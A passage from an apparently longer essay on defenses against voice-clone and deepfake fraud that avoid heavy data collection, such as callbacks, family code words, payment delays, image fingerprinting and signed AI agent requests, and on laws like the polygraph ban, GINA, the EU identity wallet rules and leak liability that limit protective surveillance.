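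In 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded from iPhones to its cloud service against a list of known child abuse images. Apple designed the tool to reveal nothing about other photos. Critics pointed out that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, such as a protest poster, and the software would search for those too. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

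Some defenses avoid this problem because they never build a system that could be turned to other uses.

### Calling back and code words

A scammer can fake a voice and the number on the screen, but usually can't answer the phone of the person they are imitating. Someone who gets a suspicious call can therefore hang up and dial a number they already have. In Britain, people who don't have their bank's number can dial 159, which connects them to most large banks.

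The evidence that checking by phone works comes mainly from individual cases, such as the fake kidnapping that a mother uncovered by phoning her husband. These cases show that a call can expose a fake, but not how often people under pressure remember to make one.

A callback fails if the scammer controls the line. Criminals in South Korea have used malicious apps that redirect a victim's call to the bank so that it reaches them instead. On some British landlines, a scammer could keep the line open by not hanging up, so the victim's next call reached the scammer again. Phone companies have since shortened the time a line stays open after the victim hangs up. Using a different phone avoids both tricks.

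A family code word, which the FBI recommends, works even when nobody answers a callback. Relatives agree on it in person, and anyone who calls asking for urgent help has to say it.

A question about a shared memory can expose an impostor without a face scan. In 2024 a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret deal. According to Bloomberg, the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

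Code words are easy to forget in a panic, and a fake kidnapper can refuse to let the "victim" speak. A scammer might also phone a daughter first, in her mother's voice, and ask her for the word. Families can prevent this by agreeing never to give the word to anyone who calls them. Keeping it in a group chat is also risky, because one hacked phone would reveal it.

### Slower payments and second approvals

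Delaying a suspicious payment gives the victim time to call someone and the bank time to stop the money before the scammer moves it on. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

How much data a bank needs depends on what triggers a payment delay. To decide that a payment is suspicious, the bank has to monitor how its customers behave. It could instead hold every first payment above, say, £5,000 to a new recipient, using only information it needs to make the payment. This simpler rule avoids profiling customers but delays many more legitimate payments, including deposits on homes.

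The effect of delays alone is hard to measure. Scam losses fell after Britain made banks refund victims, but banks introduced delays, warnings and more profiling around the same time. Delays probably work best against scams that rely on panic. Someone who has trusted an online partner for months may wait four days and still send the money. Scammers can also coach victims to split a large payment into small ones.

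Companies can require a second employee to approve large payments. Suppose a fraudster has a 10% chance of fooling any one employee. If two employees check independently, the chance of fooling both is 1%. If they join the same deepfake call, or the second trusts the first, the chance may stay close to 10%. The second employee therefore has to check through a different channel.

Requiring two approvals is a defense older than AI, and it needs no personal data beyond a record of who approved what. But it can fail when both approvals go through the same computer system. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by getting into its systems and sending payment orders that looked genuine. A phone call to a second employee might have exposed the fraud.

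### Fingerprints of abusive images

StopNCII, a free service that a British charity launched in 2021, helps adults whose intimate images, including deepfakes, have been shared without their consent. The victim selects the image on her own phone or computer, which calculates a fingerprint of it. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating companies, among them Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, compare it with the images people upload.

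An ordinary hash wouldn't work well here because it changes completely if someone resizes the picture. StopNCII uses a perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. For photos, the fingerprint has 256 binary digits. The fingerprints of unrelated pictures differ in about 128 digits, and the designers recommend treating two pictures as the same if their fingerprints differ in 31 or fewer.

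In September 2024 Microsoft said it had used StopNCII's fingerprints to act on 268,899 images in its search engine, Bing. That shows the matching can work on a large scale, but not how many victims it helped or how many copies it missed.

Heavy cropping can prevent a match, and websites that don't participate won't look for one. Someone could also submit the fingerprint of a legitimate photo to get it removed. Companies therefore need to check matched images, so a moderator may see them.

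The bigger limitation is that a fingerprint only finds copies of one picture. If an abuser makes a new deepfake of the same woman, its fingerprint will be different. YouTube's likeness detection can find new fakes because it looks for the face, but it needs a face template and has to scan everyone else's videos too. At least with these two tools, a victim who wants protection from future fakes has to give up more privacy than one who wants to remove a known image.

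### Identifying AI agents instead of people

Websites could also ask AI agents, rather than people, to identify themselves. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request to a website with the matching secret key. The website checks the signature to learn which company's agent is visiting. It doesn't need to know who is using the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025.

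This makes it harder for a scammer's software to pass as a well-known company's agent. The website can also block one operator without asking its human visitors for anything. Adoption by a large company shows that the method is practical, but it isn't evidence that fraud has fallen.

A dishonest agent can leave out the signature and pretend to be a person. Suppose a website gets 1,000 visits, 600 from people, 300 from honest agents that sign and 100 from malicious agents that don't. Malicious agents make 10% of all the visits but about 14% of the 700 unsigned ones, so people look slightly more suspicious once the website sets the signed visits aside.

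If the website makes every unsigned visitor prove they are human, people again have to supply the proof. It could instead limit how quickly any unsigned visitor can post or buy. This would barely affect a person typing at normal speed, though an operator could get around it by spreading the work over thousands of internet addresses. A signature can also identify people if websites insist on knowing which customer sent the agent, and World's AgentKit already goes partway toward this.

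## Which rules could stop protective data collection from growing?

Callbacks and second approvals need almost no new data, but a bank is free to collect voiceprints instead. Laws can influence that choice by forbidding institutions to demand a proof or penalize a refusal, preventing credentials from being used to track their holders, limiting how long data is kept, or making leaks expensive. Some of these laws have been in force long enough to have a track record.

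### Bans on asking, telling and using

Peppet describes three kinds of law that could slow unraveling: bans on asking for information, on disclosing it and on using it. A ban on asking does little by itself because people with favorable information volunteer it. A ban on disclosure can work. Banks, for example, may not publish their examiners' reports, because depositors might flee the weaker banks. But applying such a ban to ordinary people would restrict their freedom of speech. Institutions can get around a ban on use by finding substitutes for the information. Some American colleges that promise to ignore applicants' finances, for example, may favor those who apply early, since applicants who need financial aid are less likely to do so.

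Peppet prefers to ban institutions from using the information, however they got it. In criminal trials, for instance, judges tell jurors not to hold a defendant's silence against him. Peppet admits that such bans are paternalistic, because they stop transactions that both sides may want. He also admits that they are hard to pass, because the people who would gain from disclosure tend to be educated and affluent, and each new disclosure looks harmless on its own.

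### The ban on lie detectors

Before the United States restricted lie detectors at work, Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing that experts put the number of tests at more than two million a year. Private employers gave most of them to ordinary workers.

Under the U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, a private employer may not "require, request, suggest, or cause" a worker to take a lie detector test. It also may not accept or use the results, even if the worker offers them, or punish anyone for refusing a test. Workers cannot sign these rights away in an employment contract. An employer that violates the Act faces a penalty of up to $10,000, and the worker can sue for the job and lost pay.

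The ban on accepting results is the most important rule for preventing unraveling. An honest applicant gains nothing by bringing a certificate showing that she passed a test, so she puts no pressure on the next applicant to get one.

The law has large exceptions. It doesn't cover government employers, and it lets security firms and drug companies test some applicants. Other employers may request a polygraph test while investigating a theft or similar loss if the worker had access to the property and they can explain in writing why they suspect the worker. They need additional evidence before punishing the worker for failing or refusing the test, but the access and suspicion that justified the test can count as that evidence, which weakens the safeguard.

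Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that the law would eliminate 85% of tests. Applied to Kennedy's figure, that would leave about 300,000 tests a year. Neither number was measured after the ban took effect, so they show the law's intended reach better than its effect. The law has at least lasted. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employment Law Guide*, most private employers still may not use lie detectors.

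Some employers turned to written honesty tests, which the law does not cover because it defines a lie detector as a mechanical or electrical device. OTA's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by Congress's technology advisers, estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 businesses used such tests, with questions like "how often do you blush?" The report says the polygraph ban was widely believed to have renewed interest in them. Written tests existed decades before the ban, but it probably redirected some demand to them.

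### Genetic tests

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, or GINA, bars American health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide who gets coverage. It also bars most employers from requesting such information or using it in employment decisions. Without the law, people with good test results could start the unraveling by sharing them.

GINA can make it illegal for an employer to ask workers to prove their innocence with DNA, even when the test clears them. After somebody repeatedly defecated in a grocery warehouse near Atlanta, the company, Atlas Logistics, asked workers for cheek swabs to compare their DNA with the feces. The swabs cleared two of the men, who sued. Atlas argued that it had only been trying to identify a culprit and had learned nothing about anyone's health. The judge ruled that the request was still illegal, and in 2015 a jury awarded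 the men about $2.2 million, which a legal cap then reduced.

It is harder to show that GINA changed what insurers do. According to Peppet, Congress debated the law for more than ten years but passed it before most consumers could easily get genetic tests, so there was little earlier use of the information to compare against. GINA also doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Those insurers can still treat someone with a worrying result less favorably, although Florida banned this in 2020 for insurers in the state.

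### What a ban on demanding life logs would say

A law modeled on these two could forbid employers, schools, landlords and insurers to do any of the following:

1. Ask someone to keep a life log or hand one over.
2. Treat the absence of a log as evidence against someone.
3. Punish someone over a disputed recording without evidence from another source.
4. Ask someone to waive these rights in a contract.

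The hardest decision is whether an employer may accept a log that a worker offers. In the earlier example with 900 framed people, 720 could clear themselves with a log and 180 could not. If employers may accept logs, the 720 are safe but suspicion of the other 180 rises. If employers must refuse logs, as they must refuse lie detector results, the 180 don't stand out, but the 720 lose their best defense. Polygraphs are unreliable, so honest workers lose little when employers can't accept them. A log that provides a good alibi is much more valuable, and banning it would be cruel to someone facing dismissal over a deepfake.

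A compromise would let workers offer a log to answer a specific accusation and would rely on the third rule to protect workers without one. The employer might still suspect the 180 more than before, but would need other evidence, such as a witness or a door record, to act against them. The law shouldn't let the suspicion itself count as evidence, which is the loophole in the polygraph act. It should also define a life log by its use rather than by the device, or employers will ask for a watch's summaries or a phone's location history instead.

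Peppet mentions a proposal by two researchers that presidents keep encrypted diaries that not even they could open while alive, so that nobody could infer anything from a refusal to share them. This would not work for records kept as an alibi, because their owner must be able to open them.

Whether such a law can pass may depend on when it is proposed. Peppet notes that several states banned employers from requiring implanted identification chips before any employer had tried it. Few people now keep life logs for protection, so hardly anyone would lobby for the advantage a log gives them.

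### Europe's identity wallet

The EU is trying to write protections into a system for proving identity before most people use it. Its digital identity wallet is a phone app that will hold an ID card, a driver's license and other credentials, and let people show only part of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) sets these conditions:

- **Voluntary use.** Nobody may lose access to services or jobs, or be put at a disadvantage, for not using the wallet.
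- **Registration.** A company that wants data from wallets must register, state what it will ask for and ask for nothing else.
- **Pseudonyms.** A company may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the customer.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024) requires digital identity wallets to support a separate pseudonym for each service, much like Ana's. According to Avondhu Press' *European digital identity wallets*, users will also get a dashboard that shows which companies received their data and lets them report suspicious requests. The article still describes being forced to use the wallet as the main risk for users.

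Each condition has a gap. The pseudonym rule doesn't apply where a law requires identification, so a government can narrow it by passing another law. Registration mostly records what a company says it needs. The first registration rules also let each country decide whether to issue the certificate a wallet needs to check a request against the company's entry automatically. Without it, users would have to look up the entry themselves, and few will. The alternatives for people without the wallet may get slower as companies close counters, and it would be hard to prove that this unlawfully disadvantaged anyone.

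The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists excessive data requests and the linking of people's transactions among the risks of the EU Digital Identity (EUDI) Wallet. Whether transactions can be linked depends on the wallet's cryptography. *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) points out that the law requires technology that prevents such linking, but the wallet's technical design relies on ordinary digital signatures.

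Suppose Alice shows the same signed credential to a betting site and a clinic. Both receive the same signature, which they can use like a serial number to match their records. Alice's wallet can reduce this risk by getting a batch of credentials with different signatures and using each one once. But the government that issued the batch knows which signatures it gave to Alice, so it can still identify her if the betting site hands over its records.

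Alice's wallet could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature, without showing the signature. Flamini and colleagues roughly estimate that the simplest version takes about 10 milliseconds and a kilobyte of data. That version doesn't work with the security chips in current phones, which support only older signatures. The chip matters because it stops Alice from copying an anonymous credential for thousands of strangers. A version that works with these chips takes about 350 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a shop counter.

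An anonymous proof can also reveal which country issued the credential, and so probably Alice's nationality. Flamini and colleagues have designed a proof that hides the issuer among up to about 64 others and is smaller than five kilobytes. They conclude that the main technical obstacles are solved and that standards are the remaining challenge. They have an interest in seeing their own designs adopted, but they also explain that the EU hasn't used them yet because its wallets may use only cryptography from an approved list, which doesn't include zero-knowledge proofs.

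These proofs would protect Alice's past privacy even against a future quantum computer, though such a computer could forge new proofs. The weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 may make forgery possible sooner, since the simplest version of the proofs relies on pairings. Those weaknesses may also affect the elliptic curves behind ordinary signatures, so the present design may need replacing too. If officials have to change the cryptography anyway, they could add unlinkability at the same time.

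They have a little time. Every EU country was supposed to offer a wallet by December 24, 2026, but a Latvian official said practically none would, according to *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (Daily Baltic, 2026). The Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Some countries have gone ahead with their own apps, such as Romania's ROWallet, described in *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026).

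The delay could also weaken the safeguards. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warned in September that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. One such group, epicenter.works, complains in *Five problems the Commission must fix in the EU Wallet* that the Commission has reversed protections it had just agreed to, and that safeguards won in the legislature can be lost in a technical annex. The group asks for donations in the same passage, but its general point is sound because few people read the annexes.

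### Credentials that report back

Some digital credentials can notify the issuer each time somebody uses them. When a bar scans a digital driver's license at 11 p.m., its device can contact the state's server to check that the license is valid. The state then learns that the holder was at that bar at that time. In June 2025, dozens of civil liberties groups and security experts, including the American Civil Liberties Union, signed the No Phone Home statement, urging governments to build identity systems that can't report this information to the issuer.

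The bar can check the state's signature on its own device and download a list of canceled licenses once a day, without contacting the state about each customer. The state could also issue credentials that expire after a few weeks, so that it sees when a phone renews one but not where the owner shows it. The drawback is that a license canceled this morning may still work tonight. This matters little for buying a drink but more for renting a car.

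In 2025 Utah wrote similar principles into law. Its "state-endorsed digital identity" has to let people reveal only selected facts and must not let the government monitor how they use it. State bodies have to keep accepting physical ID, and they may not reward people for choosing the digital version. This last rule blocks the approach World used when it offered tokens for iris scans. Utah adopted these limits before it had a system for them to apply to, so no agency had to give anything up. That probably made the law easier to pass, but it also meant the limits were untested at first.

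Stopping automatic reports doesn't prevent tracking if the signatures can be linked, because the state can still get the bar's records and match them. Preventing tracking therefore requires both ending the reports and making signatures unlinkable, and each depends on several organizations. Woodruff and colleagues found that identity systems often fall short of known best practices, partly because improvements require cooperation among issuers, companies that check credentials, and technology providers.

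### Purpose limits, deletion deadlines and warrants

A purpose limit lets an organization use data only for the reason it gave when collecting it. The limit is much weaker if it doesn't override existing police powers. Singapore's promise to use contact tracing data only for contact tracing failed because an older law let the police obtain any data for an investigation. Germany avoided this problem with its highway toll for trucks. The toll law limits the data to collecting the toll and prohibits anyone from seizing it under any other law. That rule survived calls to open the data to the police in serious criminal cases.

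Deleting data protects people even if a later government changes what such data can be used for. Illinois requires companies to destroy biometric data when they no longer need it for the original purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with them, whichever comes first. People can sue without proving that they lost money, which is why Facebook paid $650 million. But the law exempts most banks, and three years is a long time to keep data. Hackers could still get Krebs's driver's license at least nine months after he had rented a car.

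Banks are partly right when they say, as they often do, that money laundering rules prevent them from deleting identity data. American banks have to keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. But they need to keep only a description of the identity document, such as its type and number, not a picture of it. A legislature could prohibit banks from keeping more than this and make them delete the scan and the selfie once they have approved the customer and any period for appeals has passed.

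Warrant rules apply to the data that remains. After *Chatrie*, American police will probably need a warrant for a life log, but courts may need years of lawsuits to settle which other records require one. A statute could settle this sooner. Since 2016, California has required its state and local officials to get a warrant for most electronic records, including location data held by companies. A state law like this does not bind federal agents. A warrant requirement is also of little use if an agency can buy similar data from a broker, so the law needs to cover purchases as well.

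### Expiry dates and ways to refuse

A sunset clause ends a program on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Collection under Section 702, the American foreign surveillance law, continued after the law's expiry date, so a sunset clause doesn't guarantee that collection will stop. Still, critics used the deadlines to win tighter control of the FBI.

An expiry date works better if officials must publish evidence before it arrives. South Korea's government extended its real-name rule even though malicious comments had barely fallen. With a two-year limit, it would have had to defend that result first. For an identity check, the published figures should show how much fraud it prevented, how many honest people it rejected, how many records it stores, and how often the police asked for them. An outside body should collect these figures and also assess harm to privacy, which the official evaluation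 of Britain's refund rule left out of its list of harms.

People who refuse also need another way to get the service, like the mobile ID option for new phone lines in South Korea. But a formal right to refuse can be fragile. In 2018 India's Supreme Court stopped private companies from demanding Aadhaar, the national biometric ID number. The next year parliament let banks and phone companies accept it again from customers who chose to use it. If every bank asks for the number first and makes the alternative slow, most customers will provide the number.

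### Making leaks expensive

A bank that has to refund fraud victims but pays little for a data leak has a reason to collect too much. Suppose a bank with a million customers avoids £2 million a year in refunds by checking customers' faces, and the system costs £500,000 a year to run. Each year, the bank has a 2% chance of leaking every image it stores. If a law awarded each affected customer £100, a leak would cost the bank £100 million, or £2 million a year on average. The bank would then lose an average of £500,000 a year by running the face checks.

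| Bank's policy | Refunds avoided | Running cost | Expected leak damages | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all images, no leak liability | £2 million | £0.5 million | £0 | +£1.5 million |
| Keeps all images, with liability | £2 million | £0.5 million | £2 million | −£0.5 million |
| Keeps only the latest 20,000, with liability | £2 million | £0.5 million | £0.04 million | +£1.46 million |

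These numbers are invented, but they show why leak liability needn't prevent face checks. The bank can keep nearly all the benefit by deleting the images soon after each check.

The damages should be a fixed amount, because victims can rarely prove that a particular fraud came from a particular leak. California already lets people claim at least $100 each when a company's poor security exposes certain unencrypted data, including driver's license numbers. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of one's data is itself a harm, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for a Facebook leak.

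Once a leak is large enough to bankrupt a company, damages give the company little reason to prevent a larger one. At $100 per person, IDScan would owe at least $1.3 billion for the 13 million or more people it says the breach affected, which may be far more than it could pay. The law should therefore also hold businesses liable when they hire contractors like IDScan. A car rental company would then have a reason to ask how long its contractor keeps the scans.

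### A bank that wants to stop cloned voices

If criminals began using cloned voices to call a bank that lets customers make payments by phone, the bank might plan to record every customer's voiceprint, a numerical template of the voice, and compare it with each caller's voice. It might also want to keep the recordings indefinitely and end phone banking for anyone who refuses. The plan would be weak even as security, because a clone imitates the features that a voiceprint measures. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice to get into his own account at a British bank.

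| Rule | What it changes in the plan |
|---|---|
| No penalty for refusing | Customers without a voiceprint keep phone banking and confirm payments another way |
| No tracking | If a customer proves her identity with a digital wallet, the issuer can't see that she called the bank |
| Purpose limit | The bank may not use the recordings for marketing or to judge whether someone deserves a loan |
| Deletion deadline | Recordings disappear after a set period unless a customer disputes a payment |
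| Warrant rule | The police need a judge's approval to get a voiceprint |
| Sunset clause | The program ends after two years unless published results justify it |
| Leak liability | The bank pays if its contractor loses the voiceprints |

Suppose the bank gets a million calls a month, 100 of them from clones, and its software catches 90% of the clones but wrongly flags 1% of real customers. It would flag 90 clones and about 10,000 real people. The bank might make all of them send an ID and a selfie if the rules didn't exist. Under the rules, it would have to offer an alternative to those who refuse, and would risk damages for storing the images of those who agree.

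A callback is likely to look better under these conditions. When a caller asks to send £8,000 to a new recipient, the bank employee hangs up and dials the number on file. If that number changed in the past two weeks, the bank waits or asks the customer to confirm in its app. A callback needs no voiceprint and works just as well however convincing the voice clone is. It fails if a criminal has taken over the customer's phone line, so the bank might require a second check for very large payments.

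Under these rules, a bank with evidence that voiceprints stopped more fraud than callbacks could still offer them to customers who want them. It would have to delete them on schedule and accept the risk of a leak, and it could no longer shift the privacy risks onto customers.

### What the rules would cost

Callbacks take employees' time, and so does a second way to check people who refuse the first. If each call takes four minutes, checking 10,000 flagged callers a month takes about 670 hours. A large bank can afford that staff time more easily than a small payment firm can, and customers may eventually pay for it through higher fees.

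Some fraud detection would also get worse. When a scammer tricks the real customer into paying, a callback doesn't stop the scam because the victim confirms the payment. Banks catch such cases partly by noticing unusual behavior. Deleting old recordings could also prevent investigators from recognizing a gang a year later. Lawmakers can limit the damage by setting a longer retention limit for account numbers that received stolen money than for recordings of innocent callers. Even so, a country that adopts all of these rules should expect to miss some fraud that fuller surveillance would have caught.

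Bans on drawing conclusions from missing data would be the hardest to enforce. A manager who distrusts an employee for having no life log can give a different reason for dismissing her. A polygraph test is easier to prove because it requires an examiner and produces charts. Deletion rules are also easier to check, since an auditor can search a database for records that should be gone. Regulators with small budgets would probably get more from these audits than from investigating managers' motives.

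People without official ID can be excluded with or without the rules. Someone who loses her passport while fleeing a war can't set up a digital wallet that begins with an official ID, and the right to refuse the wallet doesn't help her if the alternative is to show a passport. The EU already gives asylum seekers a right to a basic bank account, but the bank still has to establish who they are. A law could require banks to accept a letter from a refugee agency or a social worker and to start these accounts with low payment limits. A forger could exploit this too, but the limits would cap what he could steal or launder through each account.
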